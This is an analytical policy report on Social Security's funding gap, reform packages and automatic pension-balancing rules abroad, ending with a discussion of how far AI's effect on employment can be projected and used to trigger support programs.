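In the 2026 report, waiting eight years adds 0.65 points to the required tax increase, or about 0.08 points a year. The tax increase needed if it takes effect immediately rose by 0.60 points between the 2025 and 2026 reports, mostly because the outlook worsened. That immediate increase is now larger than the one the Trustees thought in 2021 would be enough in 2034. So far, the worsening outlook has added more to the required increase than delay itself has.

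Delaying reform leaves fewer people to close the 75-year gap, though the gap doesn't grow in present value. The figures of 4.25 and 4.90 points imply that the years before 2034 contain about 13 percent of the period's taxable payroll, and a late reform would collect no extra tax on it. Workers who retire before 2034 avoid the tax increase, and pensioners who die before then avoid the benefit cut. Younger workers pay for both groups, which is why the Trustees recommend acting soon enough for more generations to share the cost.

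Waiting also leaves fewer options for reform. The Congressional Research Service notes that abolishing the cap on taxable earnings would have closed the whole gap under the 2011 report's assumptions, but would close only 54 percent of it under the 2025 report's. The measure is still worth about 2 percent of payroll, but the gap has grown.

Gradual measures lose the most. *Social Security Reform with Dynamics* (Shin and Smetters, Penn Wharton Budget Model, March 2026) compared five packages that range from mostly tax increases to mostly benefit cuts.

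| Package | Main measures | Retirement fund runs out | 75-year balance, % of payroll | Benefits in 2100 | GDP in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | None | 2032 | −4.75 | n/a | n/a |
| A | Payroll tax 13.4%, cap raised to $250,000, half-rate tax above $400,000, slower cost-of-living increases | 2058 | −1.56 | 3–4% lower | +2.4% |
| B | Payroll tax 13.4%, cap raised to $250,000, slower cost-of-living increases, smaller new pensions for middle and high earners | 2038 | −1.50 | 6–19% lower | +2.0% |
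| C | Payroll tax 13.4%, smaller new pensions for middle and high earners, retirement age 69 | 2035 | −1.44 | 20–30% lower | +2.9% |
| D | Cap raised to $250,000, slower cost-of-living increases, smaller new pensions for middle and high earners, retirement age 69 | 2034 | −1.41 | 20–30% lower | +3.8% |
| E | Larger cuts to all new pensions, slower cost-of-living increases, retirement age 69 | 2033 | −0.94 | 31–40% lower | +6.1% |

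Package E leaves the smallest long-range deficit but barely changes the depletion date, because its cuts to new pensions take 20 years to phase in and its higher retirement age applies only to people aged 44 or younger in 2027. Package A leaves a larger long-range deficit but delays the retirement fund's depletion until 2058, because its tax increases start in 2027. Congress could once have prevented depletion with slow changes to future pensions, but with about six years left, it needs new revenue or cuts to current retirees' pensions.

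Benefit cuts produce better GDP figures for reasons that depend on the model. Shin and Smetters assume that people who expect smaller pensions save more, which raises investment and wages. They also measure each package against a baseline in which the government borrows to keep paying full benefits after depletion, which current law does not allow. The packages also close different shares of the 75-year gap, about 80 percent for package E and 67 percent for package A.

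The gains and losses also fall to different people. Under package E, a middle-income person aged 60 in 2026 loses about $61,000 over a lifetime, and one born in 2051 gains about $82,000. Under package A, the loss is about $31,000 and the gain about $42,000. According to *Social Security has 6 years left* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Smetters said he wanted to show a range of options and was not recommending one. He also argued that current law is harsher than package E, because at depletion it would cut pensions for 90-year-olds as well as new retirees.

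### The dispute over the word "crisis"

Critics of depletion warnings accept most of this arithmetic but dispute how politicians use it. In the Roosevelt Institute's *"Will Social Security Run Out?" Is the Wrong Question* (2026), Stephen Nuñez argues that Congress can always close the gap and that the real question is who will pay. Social Security has a depletion date because the law funds it from limited, dedicated revenue and forbids it to borrow. If pensions came out of general taxation, there would be no such date, as in Britain. Nuñez fears that talk of bankruptcy frightens people into accepting drastic and unnecessary changes. He cites polls by the National Academy of Social Insurance in which large majorities of both parties preferred packages built mainly on new revenue.

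Brookings' *Insufficient financing should not provoke dramatic changes to Social Security* objects that three recent proposals would each radically alter the program in response to a financing problem. One, from the libertarian Cato Institute, would move toward a flat benefit aimed at preventing poverty. In a statement from an advocacy group opposed to benefit cuts, Altman and colleagues say that the only reason to send the matter to a closed-door commission is to cut benefits without being held accountable.

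Some of the coverage supports the complaint. The Washington Examiner's *'Doing nothing' about Social Security means bankruptcy in four years* (2026) appeared in February 2026, but it counts to the start of fiscal year 2032 in October 2031, which was more than five and a half years away.

It is harder to establish whether alarm makes benefit cuts more likely. Most of the improvement in 1977 and 1983 came from lower costs, and Congress faced a deadline both times. Canada had no such deadline and relied mainly on higher contributions. But these are only three cases, and much of the 1977 saving came from correcting a faulty formula. The Penn Wharton results also suggest that a close deadline now favors raising revenue, because cuts limited to future retirees would take effect too late. And Bush's warning of bankruptcy in 2005 did not lead to benefit cuts.

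Advocates of early action answer that an automatic cut would be worse than any plausible reform. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, estimates in *Social Security Solvency Can Strengthen the Economy and Budget* (2026) that a typical couple retiring in 2033 would lose $18,400 a year. It cites CBO's estimate that the sudden cut would reduce output by 0.7 percent in fiscal year 2033. CBO expects the cut to leave output 1 percent higher by 2036, as people work and save more and the government borrows less. The group argues that a phased reform could secure those gains without the initial shock. Boccia (2026), writing for Cato, blames "political inertia" for the delay in reform.

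The two sides nearly agree on the cost of delay. Nuñez writes that Congress could have fixed the program at considerably lower cost at any point in the past two decades. But the two sides differ on how dangerous it is to wait for the deadline. Nuñez expects Congress to arrange temporary funding, as it did in 1981, and then negotiate.

Covering a shortfall by borrowing from other trust funds would be harder now. The retirement fund borrowed $17.5 billion in 1982, while the Congressional Research Service, using the 2021 projections, estimated the combined program's cash shortfall for 2033 at $449 billion, before adjusting for inflation. Medicare's hospital fund is close to depletion, and drawing on the disability fund would postpone the date by less than two years. The remaining source is the Treasury, which would have to borrow. CBO projects that federal debt would reach 120 percent of GDP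 in 2036 if Social Security kept paying full benefits, compared with 112 percent if benefits fell to the level of income. Congress could choose to borrow, as it chose transfers in 1994 and 2015, and pensioners would see no cut. The long-range deficit would remain, but no depletion date would force Congress to address it.

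## Rules that adjust pensions without a new law

Congress has reformed Social Security only when the program was close to missing payments. Some other legislatures have adopted automatic adjustment rules, which change benefits, contributions or the retirement age without a new vote when a measured quantity changes, such as life expectancy, the number of workers or the size of a pension fund. Around 2021, about two-thirds of the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries had at least one such rule, according to De Tavernier and Boulhol's review for the organization.

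Ordinary indexing also raises pensions automatically, in line with prices or wages each year. But it protects pensioners' incomes whether or not the program can afford it, as Social Security's cost-of-living increases did when prices rose faster than wages from 1979 to 1981. The rules in this section adjust pensions in response to the program's finances or the factors that drive them.

De Tavernier and Boulhol also count the United States among the countries with a balancing rule, because benefits there fall automatically when the reserves run out. They call that rule a "fiscal cliff". The rules in Sweden, Germany, Canada and Japan act earlier, and most act in smaller steps.

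### Sweden's balance ratio

Sweden enacted most of its present system by 1998. Contributions to the main public pension, the income pension, are fixed at 16 percent of earnings. The money pays today's pensioners, but the state credits the same amount to each worker's notional account, a record of what the worker has paid in. The accounts grow each year with average income. At retirement, the state calculates the yearly pension by dividing the balance by a figure close to the person's remaining life expectancy. That figure is set to give pensioners 1.6 percent of yearly growth in advance, so the first pension is higher, but later yearly increases are about 1.6 percentage points below the growth of average income.

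This design adjusts for longer lives and for changes in pay, but not for a fall in the number of workers. If a tenth of workers lose their jobs and average pay stays the same, the accounts keep growing while contributions drop by a tenth. *Reasons, design and performance of the Swedish automatic balance mechanism* (Settergren, 2019) explains that linking the accounts to total wages would have been safer for the system's finances. Sweden chose average wages so that pensioners' incomes would move with workers' incomes. The balance mechanism deals with the deficits this choice can produce.

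Each year the Swedish Pensions Agency calculates:

balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer fund) ÷ pension liability

The pension liability is the sum of all workers' accounts plus the pensions that current retirees can expect to receive. The buffer fund is a reserve invested largely in shares and bonds. The contribution asset is an estimate of what future contributions are worth. The agency calculates it by multiplying one year's contributions by the average time between paying in a krona and receiving it as a pension. According to Pensionsmyndigheten's *Orange rapport 2025*, the agency's yearly accounts, people pay in the average krona at age 45 and receive it at 76, a gap of 31 years. Contributions in 2025 were 366.8 billion kronor, so the contribution asset was 11,370 billion.

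If the ratio is 1 or more, pensions follow average income. If it falls below 1, a mechanism Swedes call the brake slows the growth of accounts and pensions until the system is back in balance. When the ratio recovers, both grow faster than average income until they return to the level they would have had without the brake.

The table shows the effect of a 10 percent fall in the national wage bill, the total of all wages, based on the 2025 accounts. It assumes that contributions fall by the same 10 percent. In practice they would fall by less, because unemployed people also earn pension rights.

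| Billion kronor | 2025 accounts | 10% fewer jobs | 10% lower pay | 10% fewer jobs, small buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution asset | 11,370 | 10,233 | 10,233 | 10,233 |
| Buffer fund | 2,234 | 2,234 | 2,234 | 489 |
| Pension liability | 11,859 | 11,859 | 10,673 | 11,859 |
| Balance ratio | 1.147 | 1.051 | 1.168 | 0.904 |

If the wage bill falls because a tenth of jobs disappear, the ratio drops to 1.051 and the brake stays off. Pensions continue to rise with average income, and the buffer fund covers about 37 billion kronor a year in lost contributions. With the present buffer, the wage bill would have to fall by about 15 percent before the brake came on.

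If everyone keeps their job but earns 10 percent less, the ratio goes up, because the liability shrinks along with pay. But ordinary indexing, including the 1.6-point deduction, still cuts pensions by about 11 percent without triggering the balance mechanism. The same loss of wages can therefore cost pensioners nothing or a ninth of their income, depending on whether workers lose jobs or take lower pay.

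The last column starts from a buffer of 489 billion kronor, just enough to put the ratio at 1 before the shock. The loss of jobs then lowers it to 0.904. Since 2017 the brake has applied only a third of the gap in any one year:

damped ratio = 1 + (balance ratio − 1) ÷ 3

Here the damped ratio is 0.968. If average income rises by 3 percent, pensions would normally be multiplied by 1.03 ÷ 1.016, a rise of 1.4 percent. The brake also multiplies them by 0.968, which results in a cut of 1.9 percent. The rule before 2017, which applied the full ratio, would have cut them by 8.3 percent. Each later year removes a third of the remaining gap, so pensioners lose about as much in the end but have more time to adjust.

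### The brake after 2008

The global financial crisis set off the brake for the first time. According to *Social Security on Auto-Pilot* (Bosworth and Weaver 2011), the buffer funds lost 194 billion kronor in 2008, more than 21 percent of their value. The balance ratio fell below 1, but the cut was not due until 2010 because the accounts take time to complete. The agency expected income pensions to fall by 3.3 percent that year, and Sweden had a general election that September.

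A former finance minister suggested adding 200 billion kronor of tax money to the system to prevent the cut. The government instead referred the matter to a standing group of the five parties that had agreed on the reform in the 1990s. The group kept the brake but based the calculation on a three-year average of the buffer fund's value, which spread the loss over several years. The government then lowered income tax on pensions, so very few pensioners received less after tax.

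Bosworth and Weaver see averaging as consistent with the original agreement, because it put no new money into the system. They think the tax cut evaded the rule, because the formal reduction went ahead while the treasury made up the loss. According to Settergren, indexing was negative in 2010, 2011 and 2014, and lower taxes softened or fully offset the effect each time. Settergren takes this as a sign that legislators may not accept the rule.

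The brake also affected pensioners and workers unequally. The Center for Retirement Research (2011) pointed out that it can favor workers. Suppose accounts normally grow by 5 percent a year, but grow by 4 percent for two years under the brake and then by 6 percent for two years of catching up. Money already in an account ends up almost where it would have been. Contributions made after the first two years miss the slow growth and still get the fast growth. A pensioner's monthly payment also returns to its old path, but the pensioner never gets back the money lost in the meantime.

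The pandemic did not trigger the brake. The balance ratio for 2022 was 1.0824, according to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2020*. By 2026 the surplus was so large that parliament added an opposite rule, nicknamed the gas. Starting in 2027, the system will distribute a third of the surplus when the ratio exceeds 1.15 and keep the rest as a buffer, according to the trade magazine IPE. The ratio for 2027 is 1.1472, just below the threshold. No member of parliament submitted a motion against the bill.

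### Germany's formula and its floor

German workers earn pension points, one for each year at average pay, and the government sets the value of a point every July. The value follows average earnings, with two corrections: it rises more slowly when the contribution rate goes up, and also when the number of pensioners grows relative to the number of contributors. The second correction, the sustainability factor, dates from 2004:

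sustainability factor = 1 + 0.25 × (1 − last year's ratio ÷ the previous year's ratio)

The ratio is pensioners divided by contributors. If a tenth of contributors lost their jobs and the number of pensioners stayed the same, the ratio would rise by 11 percent and the factor would be 0.972. If average pay rose by 3 percent, pensions would then rise by only 0.1 percent.

The 0.25 determines how the cost is split between pensioners and contributors. If it were 1, pensioners would bear the whole adjustment and the contribution rate could stay constant, roughly as in Sweden. At 0.25, most of the cost falls on contributors, whose rate must rise when the system's reserves are about to fall below 0.2 months of spending. Legislators can avoid that increase by paying in more from the federal budget. According to De Tavernier and Boulhol, 0.25 was intended to keep the contribution rate below 22 percent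 until 2030 and a full-career pension above 43 percent of average pay.

German politicians have interfered with the formula repeatedly. An earlier version, linked to life expectancy, passed in 1997 without the support of the Social Democrats, who abolished it after winning the next election. Their own government introduced the sustainability factor in 2004. The law also rules out cutting pensions in money terms, which prevented cuts in 2005, 2006 and 2010. Smaller increases in later years were meant to recover the difference, until parliament suspended this catch-up.

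In 2008, a year before an election, the government suspended another element of the formula, which reflects private pension saving. Pensions rose by 1.1 percent instead of 0.46 percent. In 2009, during the recession, pensions in western Germany rose by 3.38 percent, the largest increase since 1994. Part of the increase came from the sustainability factor, because the formula was still using figures from before the crisis, when employment had grown.

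Since 2019 a guaranteed level has overridden the formula. An average earner with 45 years of contributions must receive a pension of at least 48 percent of average pay, measured before income tax. The guarantee was due to expire in 2025. According to the government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stabilisierung des Rentenniveaus* (2025), the formula would then have lowered the pension level markedly from 2026. In December 2025 parliament extended the guarantee until mid-2032, according to PwC's *Bundesrat stimmt Rentenpaket 2025 zu* (2025).

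The pension level was already at 48 percent, so the guarantee now obliges the government to raise pensions in line with pay even when the number of contributors falls. The sustainability factor therefore has little effect while the large postwar generation is retiring, which is the period it was designed for. Germany seems to have given up only modest savings so far. The German Federal Government's *Absolute majority in favour of the 2025 pension package* (2025) puts the level without the guarantee at about 47 percent by 2031, one point lower than with it. Domingues, Dullien and colleagues (2025) add that federal funding for the system will stay below its 2003 peak as a share of GDP. A sudden fall in employment would make the guarantee much more expensive, since contributors and the federal budget would bear the whole loss.

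### Canada's default rule

Canada's reform of the 1990s included a rule that applies only if politicians fail to act. Every three years the chief actuary calculates the lowest constant contribution rate that would finance the Canada Pension Plan for the next 75 years. If this minimum exceeds the legal rate, the federal and provincial finance ministers are expected to agree on a remedy. If they do not, the contribution rate rises by half the difference, in steps over three years, and pensions stop rising with prices for those three years. The federal cabinet can override the rule, but only by an open decision.

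The default has never applied. Wealth Professional's *Independent panel backs OSFI's actuarial report on the CPP* gives the latest minimum as 9.21 percent for 2028 to 2033 and 9.19 percent afterwards, against a legal rate of 9.9 percent. In April 2026 the government proposed lowering the legal rate to 9.5 percent from January 2027. The chief actuary found the plan could support the cut, but Wealth Professional's *Chief actuary clears base CPP rate cut in Bill C-30* (2026) reports the fund would be 8.3 trillion Canadian dollars smaller by 2100. The cut would also use up more than half the margin that now keeps the rule from applying.

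Because the Canadian trigger is a projection, it can be disputed or manipulated. Shortly before the first report under the new law, the government dismissed the chief actuary, Bernard Dussault. His early estimates had suggested that contributions needed to rise by 0.1 percent of payroll, and he said finance officials had pressed him to change his assumptions. The government denied dismissing him because of his findings. A consultant finished the report, using assumptions that some critics found too optimistic, and concluded that the plan was overfunded by 0.1 percent.

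Forecasters acting in good faith can also reach different results. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Assessing the Sustainability of the Canada Pension Plan* (2021) explains why that office had judged the plan unsustainable, "albeit to a modest extent", while the chief actuary judged it sustainable. They differed mainly in the return they expected the fund to earn on its investments.

### Japan's long wait for inflation

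Japan introduced its adjustment in 2004. The government subtracts a "modified indexation rate" from the yearly increase in pensions. This rate is the percentage fall in the number of people paying into public pensions, plus a fixed 0.3 points to account for rising life expectancy. If prices rise by 2 percent and the number of contributors falls by 0.5 percent, pensions rise by 1.2 percent.

The adjustment can reduce a pension increase to zero, but it cannot turn the increase into a cut. If prices rise by only 0.5 percent in the same example, pensions stay flat and 0.3 points of the adjustment are not applied. If prices fall, the adjustment is not applied at all. The rule became law in 2004, but Japan had very low or negative inflation for most of the following decade, so it first took effect in 2015. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare lists only five more uses up to 2025, in 2019,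 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Since 2018 the government has carried any missed adjustment over to years with higher inflation.

The rule applied again in fiscal 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Raise Basic Pension Benefits by 1.9 Pct in FY 2026*. Inflation was 3.2 percent, wage growth was 2.1 percent and the basic pension rose 1.9 percent. It seems that the adjustment itself reduced the increase by only about 0.2 points, and that most of pensioners' loss of purchasing power came from wages lagging behind prices.

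The forecast behind the 0.3 points fixed in Japan's law also proved too low. De Tavernier and Boulhol found that life expectancy grew considerably faster than that between 2004 and 2019, especially for men.

### How often the rules ran as designed

| Country | When the rule called for restraint | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2010, 2011, 2014 | Pensions fell, but tax cuts offset some or all of the loss |
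| Germany | Most years since 2005 | Bar on cuts applied three times; one element suspended in 2008 and 2009; guaranteed level since 2019 |
| Canada | Never | Untested |
| Japan | Most years since 2004 | Applied in seven fiscal years, all since 2015 |
| Spain | 2014 to 2017 | Pensions rose by the legal minimum of 0.25 percent a year; parliament then returned to price indexing |

Spain's rule, adopted in 2013 without broad support, linked pensions to the gap between contributions and spending. It ran as written for four years. Pensioners protested as their purchasing power fell, a new government took office in 2018, and parliament suspended the rule in 2019.

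None of these five countries has let a rule impose a large, visible loss on pensioners without offsetting it. Bosworth and Weaver had expected few governments to abolish a rule outright or manipulate the data, but many to suspend it, weaken it permanently or compensate people elsewhere, especially before elections. Even so, the rules have saved money. Swedish pensions grew more slowly than they would have otherwise, and the country's contribution rate never rose. Sweden probably did best because the five parties that designed the system kept meeting, which made it hard for any of them to campaign against it. Weaver and Willén (2014), in *The Swedish pension system after twenty years*, also credit a supportive political environment, though they found that it did not protect the system from electoral pressure.

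### The argument over rules and discretion

Supporters of automatic rules stress that such rules can work from measurements. Settergren reports that Sweden rejected an "intelligent, forward looking" rule because the pension system's designers expected political pressure to overturn any judgment that pensions had to fall. The Swedish accounts use only past transactions and, once the method is fixed, are "untouched by human minds". The US Trustees' projections underestimated men's life expectancy for decades. Surprises still occur under a rule based on measurements, but the rule can correct for them as they appear.

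Rules also change what happens when politicians do nothing. In the United States, the long-range shortfall remains until the reserves run out, whereas in Sweden the correction goes ahead unless opponents assemble a majority to stop it. De Tavernier and Boulhol add that critics should compare a rule with another policy that would also balance the system, since an aging country cannot keep paying the same pensions from the same contributions indefinitely.

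The strongest objections are about who carries the risk. Sweden ruled out higher contributions, so every correction comes out of pensions, and retired people have little chance to make up the loss by earning more. Settergren acknowledges that this makes benefits more volatile, possibly more than necessary. Other rules divide the risk differently. Canada's default splits the cost between workers and pensioners, and Finland's rule changes only the contribution rate.

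Rules based on current data can also cut pensions in a slump, when households have the least to spare and lower spending deepens the recession. Germany's government defended its 2009 pension increase as part of its economic stimulus. A large buffer fund can cover lost contributions, but it has to be built in advance and may lose value in the same slump, as Sweden's did in 2008.

A rule is also a poor way to close an existing gap. Bosworth and Weaver concluded that the United States should not adopt a balancing rule until it had eliminated its long-range deficit. By the Trustees' 2026 estimate, a rule that adjusted only benefits would have to start by cutting them about a quarter.

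### A trigger for job losses

A government could use the same kind of automatic rule to start paying for help when AI reduces the demand for labor. Pension rules mostly cut spending when the wage bill falls, but this rule would increase it. The easy passage of Sweden's surplus rule suggests that legislators would have less reason to block this one, though they would also have more reason to keep it running too long. The rule would still need to be tied to something measurable that changes when people lose work.

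| Quantity | How recent the data are in pension rules | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay | Sweden confirms incomes in December of the following year | Can rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs |
| Pensioners per contributor | Germany compares the last two years | Rises with aging as well as with job losses |
| Total wages or contributions | Estonia compares the last two years | Inflation can hide a fall |
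| GDP | Greece uses the latest year | Can rise while wages fall |
| Balance ratio | Sweden's 2025 accounts set the 2027 adjustment | Moves with the stock market |
| Projected shortfall | Canada recalculates it every three years | Depends on contested assumptions |

Average pay is the least suitable index for adjusting pensions automatically, because it can rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose 50 workers earn $30,000 and 50 earn $60,000, and ten of the lower-paid lose their jobs. Total wages fall by 6.7 percent, but average pay among those still working rises by 3.7 percent.

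Italy raises the balances in workers' pension accounts in line with GDP growth. *Recent pension reforms*, in the OECD's latest *Pensions at a Glance*, treats GDP as a proxy for contribution revenue. De Tavernier and Boulhol note that this assumes a constant labor share. If AI raised output while replacing workers, and the labor share fell as a result, Italian accounts would grow faster than the contributions that have to finance them.

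The unemployment rate, which already triggers extra weeks of unemployment benefits in the United States, omits people who have stopped looking for work. It would also miss some young people whom employers never hired.

Total wages, adjusted for inflation and for the size of the working-age population, are probably the best starting point. They fall whether people lose jobs, hours or pay, and tax authorities already collect the data. A program could pay out when they drop by a set percentage, without establishing whether AI was the cause. It would also pay out in ordinary recessions, which would add to its cost, but it would avoid years of argument over whether AI closed each office or factory.

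Even this measure contains noise. Pensionsmyndigheten reports that late settlements raised Swedish contributions by 2.6 billion kronor in 2024, less than 1 percent of the total. The Swedish method multiplies contributions by 31 years, so the late settlements added about 0.007 to the balance ratio, though they reflected no change in the labor market. If employment kept falling year after year, the error would be larger and the ratio would be too high every year, because the method assumes that each year's contributions will continue at the same level.

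Averaging over several years removes much of the noise but delays the response. If total wages fall by 10 percent and stay there, a three-year average falls by 3.3 percent in the first year and 6.7 percent in the second. A program that starts when the average has fallen by 5 percent would start in the second year, and if the figures took another year to publish, the first payments would reach people in the third.

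## How far AI's effect on jobs can be projected

A program that starts paying when total wages fall can react only after people have lost income. Governments that want to raise money or train workers beforehand need some idea of what is coming. Public pension programs look like a good model, because they have published projections for decades. The case for copying them has four steps:

- Long-range pension projections were useful to legislators.
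- They were useful because aging is slow and visible in advance. The pensioners of 2060 are already alive.
- AI's effect on work is also slow and visible in advance.
- Governments can therefore project AI's effect on work and plan around the result.

### What made pension projections useful

Legislators could tell from the projections roughly where Social Security's finances were heading, but the projections of its reserves were much less reliable. Annual deficits arrived more than ten years earlier than the actuaries projected in 1983, but they have lasted mainly for the reason the actuaries expected, the retirement of the postwar generation.

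Pensions can be projected decades ahead in large part because aging is predictable. Everyone who will be 67 or older in 2060 was born by the end of 1993, so actuaries can already count them, apart from later immigrants, and need to estimate only how many will survive. The workers of 2060 are harder to count because people aged 20 to 66 that year will have been born from 1994 to 2040, and 14 of those 47 birth years are still to come.

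The law also makes pensions easier to project. Congress sets the tax rate and the pension formula, so once actuaries have estimated the population and its earnings, the rest is close to arithmetic. No law determines how many jobs a new AI system will affect.

The economic assumptions were the least reliable part of past pension projections. High inflation in the late 1970s and a recession after 2007 both made them inaccurate. A projection of AI's effect on jobs would consist almost entirely of such assumptions.

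### What a projection of AI and work would need

| | Pension cost in 2060 | Demand for workers in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Nearly all the pensioners are alive | Today's workers are countable, but not the tasks AI will take over |
| Pace of change | People age one year per year | Employers can adopt a tool within months or ignore it for years |
| Link from cause to effect | A formula in law | Depends on prices, pay and new kinds of work |
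| Evidence from the past | Long records of births and deaths | Earlier technologies, which may be poor guides |

AI resembles population aging in one respect, its slowness. Employers take time to buy a new system, reorganize work around it and trust it, so planners can learn something about the next few years from the systems already on sale. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practiced forecasters, published a median expert forecast that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) would assist 18 percent of US working hours in 2030. The forecast covers AI use rather than job losses, since AI can assist with an hour of work without eliminating it.

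Further ahead, the biggest unknown is what AI will be able to do. Actuaries can estimate the number of pensioners in 2060 because those people are already alive, but the AI systems of 2040 have not been built.

New kinds of work are hard to foresee. A team led by the economist David Autor estimated that about 60 percent of US workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. A forecaster in 1940 could have listed many of the jobs machines would take over, but not most of the jobs people would do instead.

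Even perfect knowledge of AI's abilities would not settle the number of jobs, because cheaper work can bring in more customers. Suppose AI takes over 30 percent of the labor needed for each unit of a service, at no cost, and competition passes the whole saving to customers. If labor is the only expense and pay per hour stays the same, then:

employment afterwards ÷ employment before = 0.7^(1 − e)

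Here e is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. If e is 0.5, employment falls by 16 percent. If e is 1, it doesn't change, and if e is 1.5, it rises by 20 percent. The same technology could therefore lead to a large loss of jobs or a large gain, depending on e. Economists can estimate e for existing services at existing prices, but not for prices far below any that customers have seen.

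The adjustment may also come through pay instead of jobs, if workers accept lower wages to compete with cheaper AI. Politics adds more uncertainty. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), by three economists including a former CBO director, raises the possibility that public resistance will slow AI's spread. It cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

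### Earlier forecasts of automation

People have long warned that machines would soon leave many without work. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment" and imagined a 15-hour working week within a century. In March 1964 a group of academics and activists warned President Johnson that computers and automatic machinery were breaking the link between income and jobs, and called for a guaranteed income. US unemployment fell from 5.2 percent that year to 3.5 percent in 1969.

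In the best-known modern estimate, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University calculated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". With other machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments, using official descriptions of how much each occupation depends on dexterity, creativity and social skill, and applied it to 702 occupations. They counted an occupation as high risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70 percent.

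In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a different method and got a much smaller estimate, with 9 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation. They used a survey of the tasks individual workers do, and found that people with the same job title did quite different things and that most did something hard to automate.

US employers have since added more than 20 million jobs, and unemployment fell from 7.4 percent in 2013 to 4.3 percent in 2025. This does not refute the 47 percent figure, because Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might become able to do, not how many jobs would disappear. The two decades they considered also run to 2033. Many readers nevertheless took the figure as a forecast of unemployment, and that forecast has been wrong so far.

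The ranking of occupations may be a more useful test. Frey and Osborne put the risk of automation at 79 percent for heavy truck drivers and 94 percent for accountants, and both occupations have grown. They put it at 4 percent for application software developers, partly because they regarded creativity as a barrier to automation. Thirteen years later, *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer 2026) reports data suggesting that generative AI has made finding work as hard as in a major recession for some new graduates, including those in computer science. The method was poor at identifying which occupations would come under pressure first, and a government planning retraining most needs to know that.

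### What official projections assume about AI

In its February 2026 outlook, CBO expected generative AI to raise productivity growth slightly as more businesses adopt it (CBO 2026). The previous outlook had not highlighted the technology, according to Third Way, a Washington think tank.

CBO added 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labor and capital do not explain. Dynan and colleagues note that the agency has published no figure for later years. Bove (2026) reports in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out* that the effect makes output 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would have been without AI. This is consistent with Dynan and colleagues' estimate that an extra 0.5 points a year would raise GDP by about 5 percent after a decade.

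The outlook, as quoted by the business news site Quartz, attributes the gain to "generative AI applications currently in production". If the quotation is exact, the estimate covers the spread of existing tools but not the effects of better ones. That is a defensible choice for a budget agency, but if AI progresses rapidly, the 0.1-point gain is closer to a minimum than to a central estimate.

CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) shows no visible loss of jobs to AI. It projects that unemployment will fall from 4.6 percent in 2026 back to 4.2 percent in 2032, the rate CBO considers normal when the economy is neither overheated nor weak. The share of adults working or seeking work falls from 62.5 to 61.9 percent, which CBO attributes to the changing mix of the population. Lasting displacement could appear in these projections only if CBO chose to change the normal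 rate or the participation trend.

In a January forecast, CBO (2026) says its projections are meant to fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which keeps extreme outcomes out of the headline figure. If there were a 10 percent chance of 15 percent unemployment and a 90 percent chance of 4.2 percent, the middle outcome would be 4.2 percent. The average would be 5.3 percent, however, and a careful government would want to prepare for the bad case.

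The Trustees discuss AI only as a possible source of productivity growth. The Social Security Administration sees an emerging consensus that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. But it finds "no consensus" on how large AI's effect on productivity growth will be or how long it will last. The Trustees therefore kept their long-run assumption of 1.63 percent productivity growth a year. The actuaries reason that if AI does raise productivity for a time, it will help lift growth from the slow pace of recent years to the average the Trustees assume. On that view, the existing projection already includes a moderate AI boom.

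Even under the Social Security Trustees' high-cost assumptions, demand for workers does not come close to collapsing. The Trustees assume a recession in 2026 and 2027, with unemployment peaking at 6.6 percent in 2028 before settling at 5.5 percent.

Even without a dispute over jobs, forecasters disagree considerably about productivity growth. Among the whole-economy forecasts that the Social Security Administration collected, the lowest was CBO's 1.32 percent a year for 2035 to 2055, published before CBO added its AI effect. The highest was the White House budget office's 2.41 percent for 2035. Over 20 years, output per hour would rise by 30 percent at the lower rate and 61 percent at the higher one. For nonfarm businesses, the private firms S&P Global and Moody's Analytics projected 2.04 and 2.13 percent, close to the Trustees' 2.00 percent.

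### Why a range based on the past can miss a break

A range based on past surprises, like the one from the Trustees' simulations, works only if the future varies around the same trend as the past. Suppose real pay has grown by an average of 1 percent a year for 50 years, with growth in a given year typically 2 points above or below that. If good and bad years follow each other at random, average growth over ten years will typically differ from 1 percent by only 2 ÷ √10, or about 0.6 points. A 95 percent range for that average runs from about −0.2 to 2.2 percent a year, and at the bottom of the range, pay ends the decade about 2 percent lower than it started.

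If AI pushes pay growth down to −2 percent a year and holds it there, pay ends the decade 18 percent lower than it began, far outside the projected range. The range was narrow because good years were expected to offset bad ones, which can't happen while growth stays negative.

Nobody would recognize the break at once, either. Under the old pattern, a year of −2 percent or worse happens about once in 15 years, so a first bad year would look like bad luck. Two in a row would happen by chance in about one in 220 pairs of years, which would be fairly convincing evidence of a break but would take two years to observe.

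US productivity has had several such breaks. According to the Social Security Administration, it grew by 2.78 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.28 percent from 1973 to 1995, 2.48 percent from 1995 to 2005 and 1.36 percent from 2005 to 2024. The Trustees' low-cost and high-cost assumptions span 1.33 to 1.93 percent, so three of those four periods fall outside the range and the other is barely inside it. The range describes an average over many decades, in which fast and slow periods can offset each other. That is reasonable for a 75-year balance, but a worker who loses a job in a bad decade needs help during that decade.

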